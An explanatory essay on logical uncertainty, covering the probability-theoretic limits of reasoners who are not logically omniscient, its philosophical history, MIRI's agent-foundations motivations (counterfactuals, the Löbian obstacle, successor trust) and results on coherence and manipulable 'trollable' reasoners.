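# Logical uncertainty, and whether to work on its theory before it is needed

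## What is logical uncertainty, and why does ordinary probability theory leave no room for it?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A person may understand every line of a computer program and still not know what it will print, because nobody has run it and tracing it by hand would take too long. Standard probability theory cannot express this uncertainty, since it describes reasoners who know every consequence of what they believe. Philosophers have discussed this limitation since the 1960s, and it became a research topic in AI safety in the 2010s.

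*Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, explains the idea with a black box. A ball enters through the box's only input chute, passes through some elaborate contraption, and drops out of one of two output chutes. One reasoner does not know which contraption the box contains and so lacks information about the world that no amount of thinking will supply. This is empirical uncertainty, which Soares and Fallenstein call "environmental". Another reasoner has the blueprints and understands how every part works, but cannot figure out in the time available where the ball will come out. This reasoner has all the information and lacks only computation, which is logical uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the paper in *New report* as the third of six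 reports on its research agenda.

Most real situations mix empirical and logical uncertainty. A poker player who cannot see an opponent's cards is empirically uncertain. If she could see them but had not yet worked out which hands they can make, she would be logically uncertain, even though she knows the rules. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which presents an algorithm for assigning probabilities to all arithmetical statements, gives a simple test for telling the two apart, which is whether thinking can change one's beliefs without new observations. Thinking about a known program can change one's beliefs about what it does, but somebody has to look at a tossed coin to learn how it landed.

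Mathematics supplies purer examples. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asked for the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, which seems sensible even though nothing here is random and the definition of pi determines the digit. Yuan noted that mathematicians had not proved that all digits of pi appear equally often in the long run, so people in 2016 could not use such a theorem to justify the 1/10.

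Soares's own example is a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and gives up once it has tried every proof of less than a googol (10^100) symbols. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. In 2015 a competent programmer could have written the program in an afternoon, but nobody could have said whether it would succeed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found while working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified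 the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it.

Seventeen million lines is a great deal of text, but it is nowhere near a googol symbols. So if the program searches among proofs written in Lean, people now know its output: it finds one. They know this without having run the search, which no physical computer could finish by brute force. And no experiment or measurement settled the matter. The answer followed all along from definitions and axioms that mathematicians already had. (Most people learned of it by reading the news, of course, and how far to trust the news is an ordinary empirical question. But the news added nothing to the premises from which the hypothesis follows.)

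### Programs as sentences of arithmetic

Showing exactly where probability theory fails in such cases requires claims with precise consequences, so logicians use sentences, which are statements in a formal language that are either true or false. Logical uncertainty therefore differs from fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "this man is tall" can be partly true. A sentence about a digit of pi is entirely true or entirely false, even if the reasoner doesn't know which. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line.

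The standard axioms for the whole numbers are called Peano arithmetic, or PA. They state how zero, the "next number" operation, addition and multiplication behave. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number.

That is enough to express claims about software. At any moment during a run, the contents of a computer's memory form a string of symbols, which can be read as the digits of a single large number. A run is then a list of numbers, each obtained from the one before by a fixed arithmetical rule, and the whole list can itself be encoded as one number. The claim "this program prints 1" becomes "there is a number that encodes a run of this program, and the run ends by printing 1." If the program does stop and print 1, PA proves that sentence, because the full record of the run amounts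 to a proof. The same goes for the ball in the black box, provided that the blueprints determine each step of its path, so a reasoner who has the blueprints but is unsure what the ball will do is unsure of a theorem.

### From three axioms to omniscience

Probability theory has three axioms. No probability is negative. A statement that is true in every possible case has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

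Suppose that A implies B. Then B can be true in two ways: A is true and brings B with it, or B is true without A. These exclude each other, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B), which means a statement is never more probable than anything it implies. So far this is unobjectionable, and people who violate the rule in everyday judgments usually accept the correction.

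Let A be the axioms of PA used in a proof, joined by "and," and let B be the statement it proves. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms has P(A) = 1. Since A implies B, P(B) is at least P(A), so P(B) is also 1. If the proof refutes B instead, the same argument gives "not B" a probability of 1, so P(B) is 0.

This argument applies however long the proof is. A theorem two lines from the axioms and one 17 million lines away must both have probability 1, even before anyone has looked for a proof. By this standard, Yuan's ten probabilities of 1/10 are all wrong, because one should be 1 and the other nine 0. The argument assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

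Someone who is certain of the axioms but gives a theorem a probability of only 1/10 has assigned the other 9/10 to cases where the axioms hold and the theorem fails, which logic rules out. Soares and Fallenstein called such cases impossible possibilities. A limited reasoner must still consider them because it has not found the contradiction. For example, someone who doesn't know whether the search program will find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to consider both outcomes, even though one of them is impossible.

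Certainty about the axioms does not force the probability of every sentence to 0 or 1. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in the slightly stronger form that J. B. Rosser gave it in 1936, implies that if PA is consistent, there are sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, and these can have intermediate probabilities. Adding more axioms still leaves some sentences undecidable, as long as the enlarged set is consistent and some program can list it. But this exception is little help to a limited reasoner. A proof exists for the value of the 10^100th digit of pi, and for the output of any program that eventually stops, so the only obstacle is the work of finding it. The reasoner also can't first sort the sentences and then reserve intermediate probabilities for the undecidable ones, because work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 showed that no program can tell, for every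 sentence, whether a proof of it exists.

The problem extends beyond mathematics to ordinary learning from evidence. To update on evidence e, a Bayesian needs the probability of e given each hypothesis h, and Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that this probability depends on what h implies. Suppose a reasoner has blueprints for two machines, thinks each equally likely to be in the black box, and sees the ball leave by the left chute. If the first machine sends balls left and the second sends them right, the observation proves that the first is inside. If both send balls left, the observation doesn't help tell them apart. A reasoner who has not traced the machines does not know which of these situations it is in, so it cannot say what it has learned, and its empirical uncertainty persists because of its logical uncertainty.

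### How philosophers met the problem

Soares traced the topic back as far as Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and George Boole in 1854. The modern discussion dates from 1967, when two papers raised the difficulty directly. One was by Leonard Savage, a statistician who had done much to establish probability as a measure of personal belief. His *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* describes a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize was worth. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) treats this as a general challenge to find a way to represent uncertainty that lets a person learn from thinking or computing alone.

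In the other paper, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, Ian Hacking proposed weakening the axiom. A person should give probability 1 to a logical truth only if she knows that it is one, and until then may treat it as possibly false. The standard defense of the stronger axiom is the Dutch book argument, according to which anyone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Such a set exists against someone who prices a bet on each digit at ten cents on the dollar, because an opponent can buy the bet on the correct digit. But the opponent has to know that digit, and a bookmaker as ignorant as the customer has no way to identify it. Hacking's rule therefore seems right for people who share the same ignorance, though it allows a person to be unsure about the digit without giving her any reason to prefer 1/10 to 9/10.

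I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, was interested in how probabilities change as a person thinks. The rules of chess and the position on the board already determine whether White can force a win, so a player who thinks for ten minutes gathers no new evidence, but the probability she assigns to winning still changes as she looks further ahead. Good called these probabilities dynamic and regarded them as a normal part of reasoning, for chess programs as well as for people.

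The problem also arose in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the excess, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians have trouble explaining this support. If the evidence E is old and certain, then P(E) = 1, and the probability of the hypothesis H given E is P(H), so E cannot raise the probability of H.

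Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) argued that physicists learned a logical fact in 1915, namely that general relativity implies the shift. To make room for this kind of learning, Garber relaxed the assumption of logical omniscience. He treated "H implies E" as a new basic statement whose probability the axioms do not fix in advance. He tied the statement to its meaning by requiring that anyone who accepts both H and "H implies E" also accept E. He showed that consistent probabilities can meet this condition while giving such statements probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so learning that H implies E can raise the probability of H. The reasoner is still omniscient about simple combinations of "and," "or" and "not."

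Philosophers still disagree about whether this solves the puzzle about Mercury. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017) argues that no approach of this type can, and that classical Bayesian theory has simpler ways to solve it. Later versions let the hypothesis explain the evidence without strictly implying it, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticizes those versions as either unsound or poorly motivated. One objection is that a physicist today has known for years both that Mercury's orbit shifts and that relativity predicts it. She has nothing left to learn on either point, yet the orbit still seems to support the theory. This counts against Garber's account of evidence, but it counts much less against his starting point, that people discover implications and reasonably change their minds when they do.

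Haim Gaifman, who had proved a basic theorem in 1964 about probabilities on logical sentences, went further than Garber in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His reasoner works with a limited set of sentences, and its probabilities have to respect only proofs that stay within that set. A theorem whose proof uses sentences outside the set can have any probability that the remaining constraints allow. As the reasoner adds sentences to the set, more proofs fit, the constraints tighten, and the reasoner gets closer to logical omniscience.

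Other philosophers, including Declan Smithies, keep omniscience as a requirement on ideally rational minds and regard human ignorance of logic as an excusable failing. *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, also keeps the strict standard. It treats a person who is unsure about a digit of pi as incoherent and proposes a way to measure how incoherent she is. The measure is roughly the loss that a fully informed opponent could be sure of inflicting on her, in proportion to the stakes. On this view, logical uncertainty needs no separate calculus, because it is a measurable departure from ordinary probability theory, and a calculation that settles the digit reduces that departure to zero. Someone who gives each possible digit a probability of 1/10 can work out her own rate of incoherence, since it is the same whichever digit is correct,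 but she cannot work out which of the ten probabilities to raise.

A standard that only an omniscient reasoner can meet is little help to a student who has not yet filled in a truth table, or a programmer who has not yet run the code, and wants to know what to believe in the meantime. Soares and Fallenstein knew much of this history and judged in 2015 that a satisfactory theory did not yet exist. They reduced the problem to two questions: what exactly impossible possibilities are, and how a reasoner should distribute its initial probabilities over them.

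## Why is it a problem for an advanced agent in particular?

MIRI's 2015 papers make two claims about logical uncertainty, usually together. The first is that any capable agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, must reason under logical uncertainty because it cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. The second is that people cannot trust such an agent until they understand what makes this kind of reasoning reliable. According to MIRI's abstract for its logical uncertainty paper, most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, so builders of highly reliable artificial reasoners need a better theory of it. But someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. People make plans and write software without any theory of logical uncertainty, and others often trust them to do it.

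### Deciding before the computation is finished

In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) list three everyday tasks that involve logical uncertainty: judging a plan, predicting what a piece of software will do, and working out what an observation implies. An agent that schedules deliveries may know every address and driving time and still not know whether forty vans can finish by six o'clock, because there are too many possible routes to check. An agent that can read a program but has not run it may not know what the program will do. As with the two machines in the black box, observations can also be hard to interpret. An agent that detects an odd vibration in a turbine may need hours of simulation to learn which faults would cause it.

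Faster hardware does little to help an agent search every possible plan. If each step of a plan offers ten options, there are 10^20 plans of twenty steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead. Clever search methods skip most plans, but then the agent has to guess about the ones it skipped.

A small example shows what such an agent needs. Suppose it must decide whether to launch a program on another machine. It has the code and knows that the program will run for 10^12 steps and then print 1 or 0. Launching gains 10 units if the output is 1 and loses 5 otherwise, while not launching gains nothing. The agent has time for only 10^9 steps of its own before it must decide, a thousandth of what it would need to trace the program. If p is its probability that the output is 1, the expected gain from launching is

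10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is positive only if p is greater than 1/3. With p = 0.4 the agent should launch, for an expected gain of 1. With p = 0.2 it should not, since it would expect to lose 2.

Standard probability theory permits only 0 or 1 here, and also gives the wrong value for further thinking. Suppose p is 0.4 and somebody offers to tell the agent the output in advance. The agent would then launch only if the output is 1, which raises its expected gain from 1 to 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it should pay up to 3 units for the answer. A logically omniscient agent would pay nothing, because it would already know the answer. A limited agent therefore cannot use a theory that assumes omniscience to decide when to keep computing and when to act.

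The agent also needs accurate probabilities. Suppose it meets a thousand such programs, gives each a probability of 0.4 and launches them all. If 400 of them print 1, it gains 4,000 units and loses 3,000. If only 200 do, it gains 2,000 and loses 4,000.

The builders of an advanced agent could compare its probabilities with the outcomes, but Soares and Fallenstein think that testing is not enough when mistakes could be catastrophic. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that to trust a system, builders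 also need a precise account of the problem it is meant to solve and of why it should succeed in situations nobody tested.

In an earlier version of the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called it crucial in safety-critical applications "that the theory come first". The later version requires only that "certain theoretical insights" come first. The oscillator example fits this weaker claim better. It shows that tests can miss important things, but the designers had missed a fact about their laboratory that a theory of logical uncertainty would not have told them.

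### Agents inside the world they model

An agent's own computation is also part of the world it has to predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties this causes, compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, affecting it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, so he may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her decisions are facts about it. The paper calls agents like Emmy embedded.

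Emmy cannot hold a complete model of her world, because it would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is. She also cannot predict her own decision by simulating herself, because the simulated Emmy would have to simulate herself too, and so on without end. The same regress occurs when two agents try to predict each other by running each other's programs. So even if Emmy knew the laws of physics and the exact starting state of a deterministic universe, and therefore had no empirical uncertainty, she would be unsure of almost everything that would happen. An embedded agent therefore cannot avoid logical uncertainty, however fast its hardware.

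The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, resembles Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so it is never part of any environment it considers. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to let ideal agents model one another. They imagined a device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. This prevents an endless regress of agents modeling each other. However, the agents still need unlimited processing power, which lets them know every consequence of their beliefs, so reflective oracles address self-reference but not logical uncertainty.

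An embedded agent also has to work out which possible worlds contain it and how likely each one is, and a theory of logical uncertainty alone would not solve this problem. The research agenda treats it as a separate problem, called naturalized induction. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of logical uncertainty was necessary even to state the problem precisely, but they did not suggest it would be sufficient.

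### Acts the agent will not take

To choose between actions, an agent compares what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is deterministic, its code and its situation already settle which action it will take, and logic rules out the others. The agent must therefore ask what would happen if its program did something it does not do. Such questions are called logical counterfactuals. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for any "if" statement about what would follow from something impossible. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* explains that standard theories make all such statements trivially true.

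The usual mathematical tools fail here too. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is zero divided by zero if the agent is certain that it will not do A. Formal logic has a different kind of "if A then B", called material implication, which is false only when A is true and B is false. So if A is false, the statement is true whether or not B is true.

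*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how this can mislead a procedure that recommends actions. The available actions are High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a trivial program that always picks Low. The procedure starts with the best payoff and looks for a proof in PA that some action leads to it. PA proves that the agent does not pick Med, so it also proves "if the agent picks Med, the payoff is 3." If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

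Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons about itself and takes a five-dollar bill when it could have had a ten. It searches for proofs about how much money it gets from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the five pays more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0." If S had a proof within the agent's reach, the agent would find it and take the five. Both halves of S would then be true, the second because its condition, that the agent takes the ten, is false. So a proof of S would make S true. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if a system such as PA can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, the system can prove the sentence itself. S therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five.

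A different failure appears in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, both are certain to make the same choice. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent evaluates an action only by what it physically causes. Neither player's choice affects the other's, so the agent assigns its copy some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p, while defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth more whatever p is, so both players defect and get 1, when both could have had 2. The calculation includes cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen.

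Many decision theorists accept this result and consider defecting rational. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) disagrees and points out that the opponent need not be a perfect copy. It might be the agent's programmers, who know its code well enough to predict its choice 90 percent of the time. If they match its choice that often, an agent that cooperates gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and one that defects gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal decision theorist would reply that this arithmetic treats a correlation as a causal effect.

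An agent that has not finished deciding can use logical uncertainty to give every action a positive probability. This avoids division by zero, but the resulting probabilities can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent reasons that if it goes right, it is probably broken, so going right looks terrible even if that path is better. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random gives it real experience, but what it learns may not apply to deliberate choices. For example, an employer may forgive a security guard for a single unpredictable theft, but would not hire one who steals as a matter of policy.

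A theory of logical uncertainty alone would therefore not remove this difficulty. The research agenda says such a theory seems necessary for a satisfactory account of counterfactuals, but in *Two Attempts* Soares and Fallenstein say only that it might plausibly "shed some light" on them. They were not sure that a general method exists. Some counterpossibles do seem to make sense, however. For example, if P equaled NP, meaning roughly that every puzzle whose answers are easy to check was also easy to solve, much of the encryption that protects the internet would be breakable. This claim would still seem right after somebody proved that P does not equal NP. Kocurek argues that the problem of counterpossibles in decision theory depends on a fairly strong assumption that rarely applies to people but may apply to artificial agents.

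### Successors smarter than the agent

People may build a superhuman system indirectly, by building an agent that improves itself or designs a better one. Much would then depend on how well the original agent judges its successor. It cannot do this by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because it would then be at least as smart as the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and MIRI calls reasoning within this limit Vingean reflection. This is a case of logical uncertainty, because the agent can read the successor's code and still not know what the successor will do.

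People have managed something similar. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. The article *Vingean reflection* explains that they still had good reason to believe it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so, because they knew how it searched through possible games.

Building a smarter successor is dangerous, so an agent might first want a proof that it's safe, as engineers sometimes do for autopilot software. Suppose the agent and its successor both reason from a set of axioms T, and the successor will act only when it has proved from T that an action is safe. The agent can't list those actions in advance, so to approve the successor it needs the general principle that whatever T proves is true.

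Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. If T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency, but the general principle would let it do so. Under that principle, if T proved that 0 = 1, then 0 would equal 1. Since 0 does not equal 1, T does not prove it, so T is consistent. Löb's theorem makes the limit more exact by showing that T can prove "if T proves this sentence, the sentence is true" only for sentences it already proves. The agent can therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions only where it could reach them itself. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle.

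The agent could use stronger axioms than its successor, but then every generation would reason from weaker axioms than the one before. The obstacle also affects an agent that never builds another agent, because its own future self is a kind of successor. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that cannot trust its own reasoning should even consider its continued existence valuable. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and trust its future selves without a reason. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such an agent can put off a task forever, since it always believes it will do the task later.

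It is less clear how far these theorems apply to real systems, since few people expect an advanced AI to act only on proofs. In comments to reviewers, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published, MIRI said the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. The research agenda reported that many of the same obstacles carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. But Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99 percent sure of its successor's conclusions without claiming that all of them are true.

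Building on Armstrong's observation, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched proofs in *Understanding Trust* that certain expected-utility maximizers would have no incentive to modify themselves, as long as their rewards depend only on how they behave. One of these agents chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Another decides one situation at a time, which is more realistic, but the simplest proof for it assumes that its separate choices will not work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain. Probability may therefore remove the Löbian obstacle without giving the agent a good reason to trust its successor.

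Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that an agent reasoning perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They still wanted to study successors separately, because people make mistakes and mistakes here could be especially harmful. But a theory of logical uncertainty would not correct an agent's goals. If those goals are wrong, good predictions about a successor are of little use, since the agent may approve a successor that pursues the same goals more effectively.

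A more limited approach avoids the general question of trust. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring a system that can rewrite itself to supply a proof with every modification. A fixed checker can verify each proof without assuming that everything the system will ever prove is true. This works for properties that people can state precisely. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of verifying that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, which existing methods could do. They thought verifying an artificial general running a whole war would be a different problem altogether.

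## How can a limited reasoner put consistent probabilities on mathematical sentences?

The first of Soares and Fallenstein's two questions was what impossible possibilities are. Researchers' standard answer in 2015 was to start from an ideal of consistency that no program can meet, then weaken it until a limited reasoner can follow it.

### Coherent probabilities

Suppose a reasoner accepts the axioms of PA and gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. Let φ and ψ (the Greek letters phi and psi) stand for any two sentences. The numbers are coherent if they meet three conditions, which *Logical thermodynamics*, a proposal for agents that trust their own reasoning, lists:

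- If the axioms prove φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms refute φ, then P(φ) = 0.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

The third condition holds because whenever φ is true, ψ is either true or false. The condition rules out some combinations of probabilities that look reasonable. Suppose P(φ) and P(ψ) are both 0.6 and P(φ and ψ) is 0.1. Then "φ and not ψ" has probability 0.5, and so does "ψ and not φ". These three cases add up to 1.1, so the remaining case, where both sentences are false, would need probability −0.1.

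The list assumes that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains a paper that used similar conditions, and some commenters tried to derive the assumption from them. They could not even show that "φ and ψ" is as probable as "ψ and φ". Yuan makes the assumption a separate condition, which makes the condition on refuted sentences unnecessary. If the axioms refute φ, then "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ" are both equivalent to φ. The third condition then gives P(φ) = 2P(φ), so P(φ) must be 0.

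The central theorem, which Yuan credits to Gaifman, is that probabilities on sentences are coherent exactly when they match some probability distribution over complete theories. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. P(φ) is then the chance that a theory drawn from the distribution contains φ. PA is not complete, but it can be extended to a complete theory in infinitely many ways by settling the sentences it leaves undecided. Soares and Fallenstein trace the study of probabilities on sentences to the logician Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and to Gaifman in 1964.

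One half of the proof starts with a probability distribution over complete theories that extend PA. Each of these theories contains all of PA's theorems, so theorems get probability 1 and refuted sentences get 0. The theories that contain φ divide into those that also contain ψ and those that contain "not ψ", which gives the third condition.

For the other half, we start with coherent probabilities and use them to build a complete theory at random. We list all the sentences and include the first, φ₁, with probability P(φ₁), and otherwise include its negation. We then do the same for the second sentence, φ₂, using its probability given the first choice, and continue down the list in the same way. The chance of including φ₂ is P(φ₁ and φ₂) + P(not φ₁ and φ₂), which equals P(φ₂) by the third condition, and similar sums work at every later step. The resulting theory contains each sentence or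 its negation. It is also consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences, and the procedure has no chance of choosing a finite set that the axioms refute.

Coherence leaves room for some uncertainty. For example, Yuan points out that a reasoner who is certain of PA may be unsure whether PA is consistent, since PA cannot prove that it is. If she comes to believe that PA is consistent, she can drop the complete theories that contain the negation. But every complete theory that extends PA contains the correct digits of pi, so a coherent reasoner is never unsure about them.

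### Why no program can be coherent over PA

Coherent probabilities exist, but no program can compute them. If one could, it could also sort sentences by answering "yes" when a sentence's probability was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would therefore answer "yes" to everything PA proves and "no" to everything PA refutes.

Church and Turing had shown that no program can pick out exactly the provable sentences. The sorter has an easier job, since it may give either answer about an undecidable sentence, but no program can do even that job if PA is consistent. Given such a sorter, a programmer could write a program, D, that obtains a copy of its own code (a standard trick), forms the sentence "D prints 1" and passes it to the sorter. D then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

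D stops whichever answer the sorter gives, so PA can prove what D prints from the record of the run. If the sorter answers "yes", D prints 0, so PA refutes the sentence and the answer should have been "no". If the sorter answers "no", D prints 1, so PA proves the sentence and the answer should have been "yes".

This holds for any computer, however fast. A limited reasoner can at best hold probabilities that are not yet coherent and improve them over time.

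### Keeping every case that looks consistent

In a 2014 report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, Paul Christiano, then a student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. According to the abstract, which MIRI published, the main difficulty is relaxing the demand for consistency enough that a limited reasoner can meet it, while still allowing the reasoner to draw useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence.

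The basic idea, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it in their agenda, is that a limited reasoner treats as possible any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that looks consistent so far. When it finds a contradiction in an assignment, it discards that assignment. If it follows the usual Bayesian rule, it scales up the probabilities of the remaining assignments in proportion so that they again add up to 1. Impossible possibilities are the assignments that contain a contradiction the reasoner has not found yet.

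Whether an assignment of truth values looks consistent depends on how thoroughly the reasoner checks it. A common minimum is propositional consistency, which requires only that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" lead to no contradiction. An assignment that makes "φ and ψ" true and φ false fails this test. If ψ implies "not φ" only through a long proof about numbers, an assignment that makes both φ and ψ true passes until the reasoner finds the proof. A truth table can always settle propositional consistency, but it doubles in length with each additional basic statement.

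The wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty*, on the discussion site LessWrong, raises a puzzle about giving a false mathematical claim any probability above 0. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/2 to a false claim about a digit of pi. In logic, a false mathematical claim implies everything, including that she will win a billion dollars, so it seems that she should value a bet on the digit at half a billion dollars. But to derive the billion dollars from the claim, she would have to find the contradiction in it. She would then discard every assignment of truth values that makes the claim true, and its probability would fall to 0. Until then, an assignment can make the claim true and "I will win a billion dollars" false.

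For example, suppose a reasoner knows of no connection between φ and ψ and gives each of the four possible truth assignments a probability of 1/4. It then proves that φ implies ψ, which rules out the assignment where φ is true and ψ is false.

| φ | ψ | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 0 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 |

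P(φ) falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and P(ψ) rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This seems reasonable, because a claim becomes less plausible when we learn that it implies something doubtful, and more plausible when we learn that it follows from something plausible. Similarly, some people become less confident in the axiom of choice when they learn of the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom to show that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size.

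Now suppose that the reasoner proves that φ implies each of n sentences, ψ₁ to ψₙ, which it had considered unrelated to φ and to one another. If φ is true, all n must be true, which leaves one case. If φ is false, each can be true or false, which leaves 2ⁿ cases. All the cases are equally probable, so

P(φ) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

After ten such proofs P(φ) is 1/1,025, and after twenty it is less than one in a million.

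This calculation does not depend on whether φ is true. Every sentence implies every theorem, because "if φ, then ψ" is true whenever ψ is. So if the ψs are theorems that the reasoner does not yet recognize as such, all n implications are provable whether φ is the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is odd or the claim that it is even.

### Misleading someone with true proofs

A person can therefore mislead such a reasoner without lying. She finds a theorem ψ and shows the reasoner only that φ implies it. The reasoner then discards the case where φ is true and ψ is false, which lowers P(φ). If she had shown it a proof of ψ, the reasoner would have discarded both cases where ψ is false, and P(φ) would have stayed at 1/2. If the reasoner later proves ψ, P(φ) returns to 1/2, but by then she may have found more theorems that it does not recognize.

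She can also push P(φ) up by choosing false sentences that the reasoner has not yet refuted and proving that each implies φ. Each proof doubles the odds of φ, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the odds start at 1 to 1, ten proofs that push P(φ) down lower them to 1 to 1,024, and twenty that push it up then raise them to 1,024 to 1.

Even one proof can change a decision. The agent that was choosing whether to launch a program should launch it if the probability that the program prints 1 is greater than 1/3. If that probability is 0.4, the odds are 2 to 3. One misleading implication can halve the odds to 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25, so the agent does not launch the program.

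Abram Demski proved in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) that replacing the equal probabilities of the four cases with other starting probabilities does not help, as long as a program can compute them. The simplest version of the result, which Demski attributes mainly to Scott Garrabrant, covers any computable probabilities that respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and give no theorem a probability of 0. For any sentence φ whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, a "troll" who chooses which theorems to show the reasoner can push φ's probability as close to 0 or to 1 as they like.

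The proof uses the impossible sorter again. The troll needs a theorem t whose probability, given φ, is at most 1/2. One must exist, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given φ, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. Anyone could then sort provable sentences from refutable ones by computing their probabilities given φ, which is impossible. The troll can find t by going through the theorems one by one. She then shows the reasoner that φ implies t. This removes at least half of the probability from the cases where φ is true and none from the cases where φ is false, so the odds of φ fall by at least half. The reasoner's new probabilities are still computable, so she can repeat the process.

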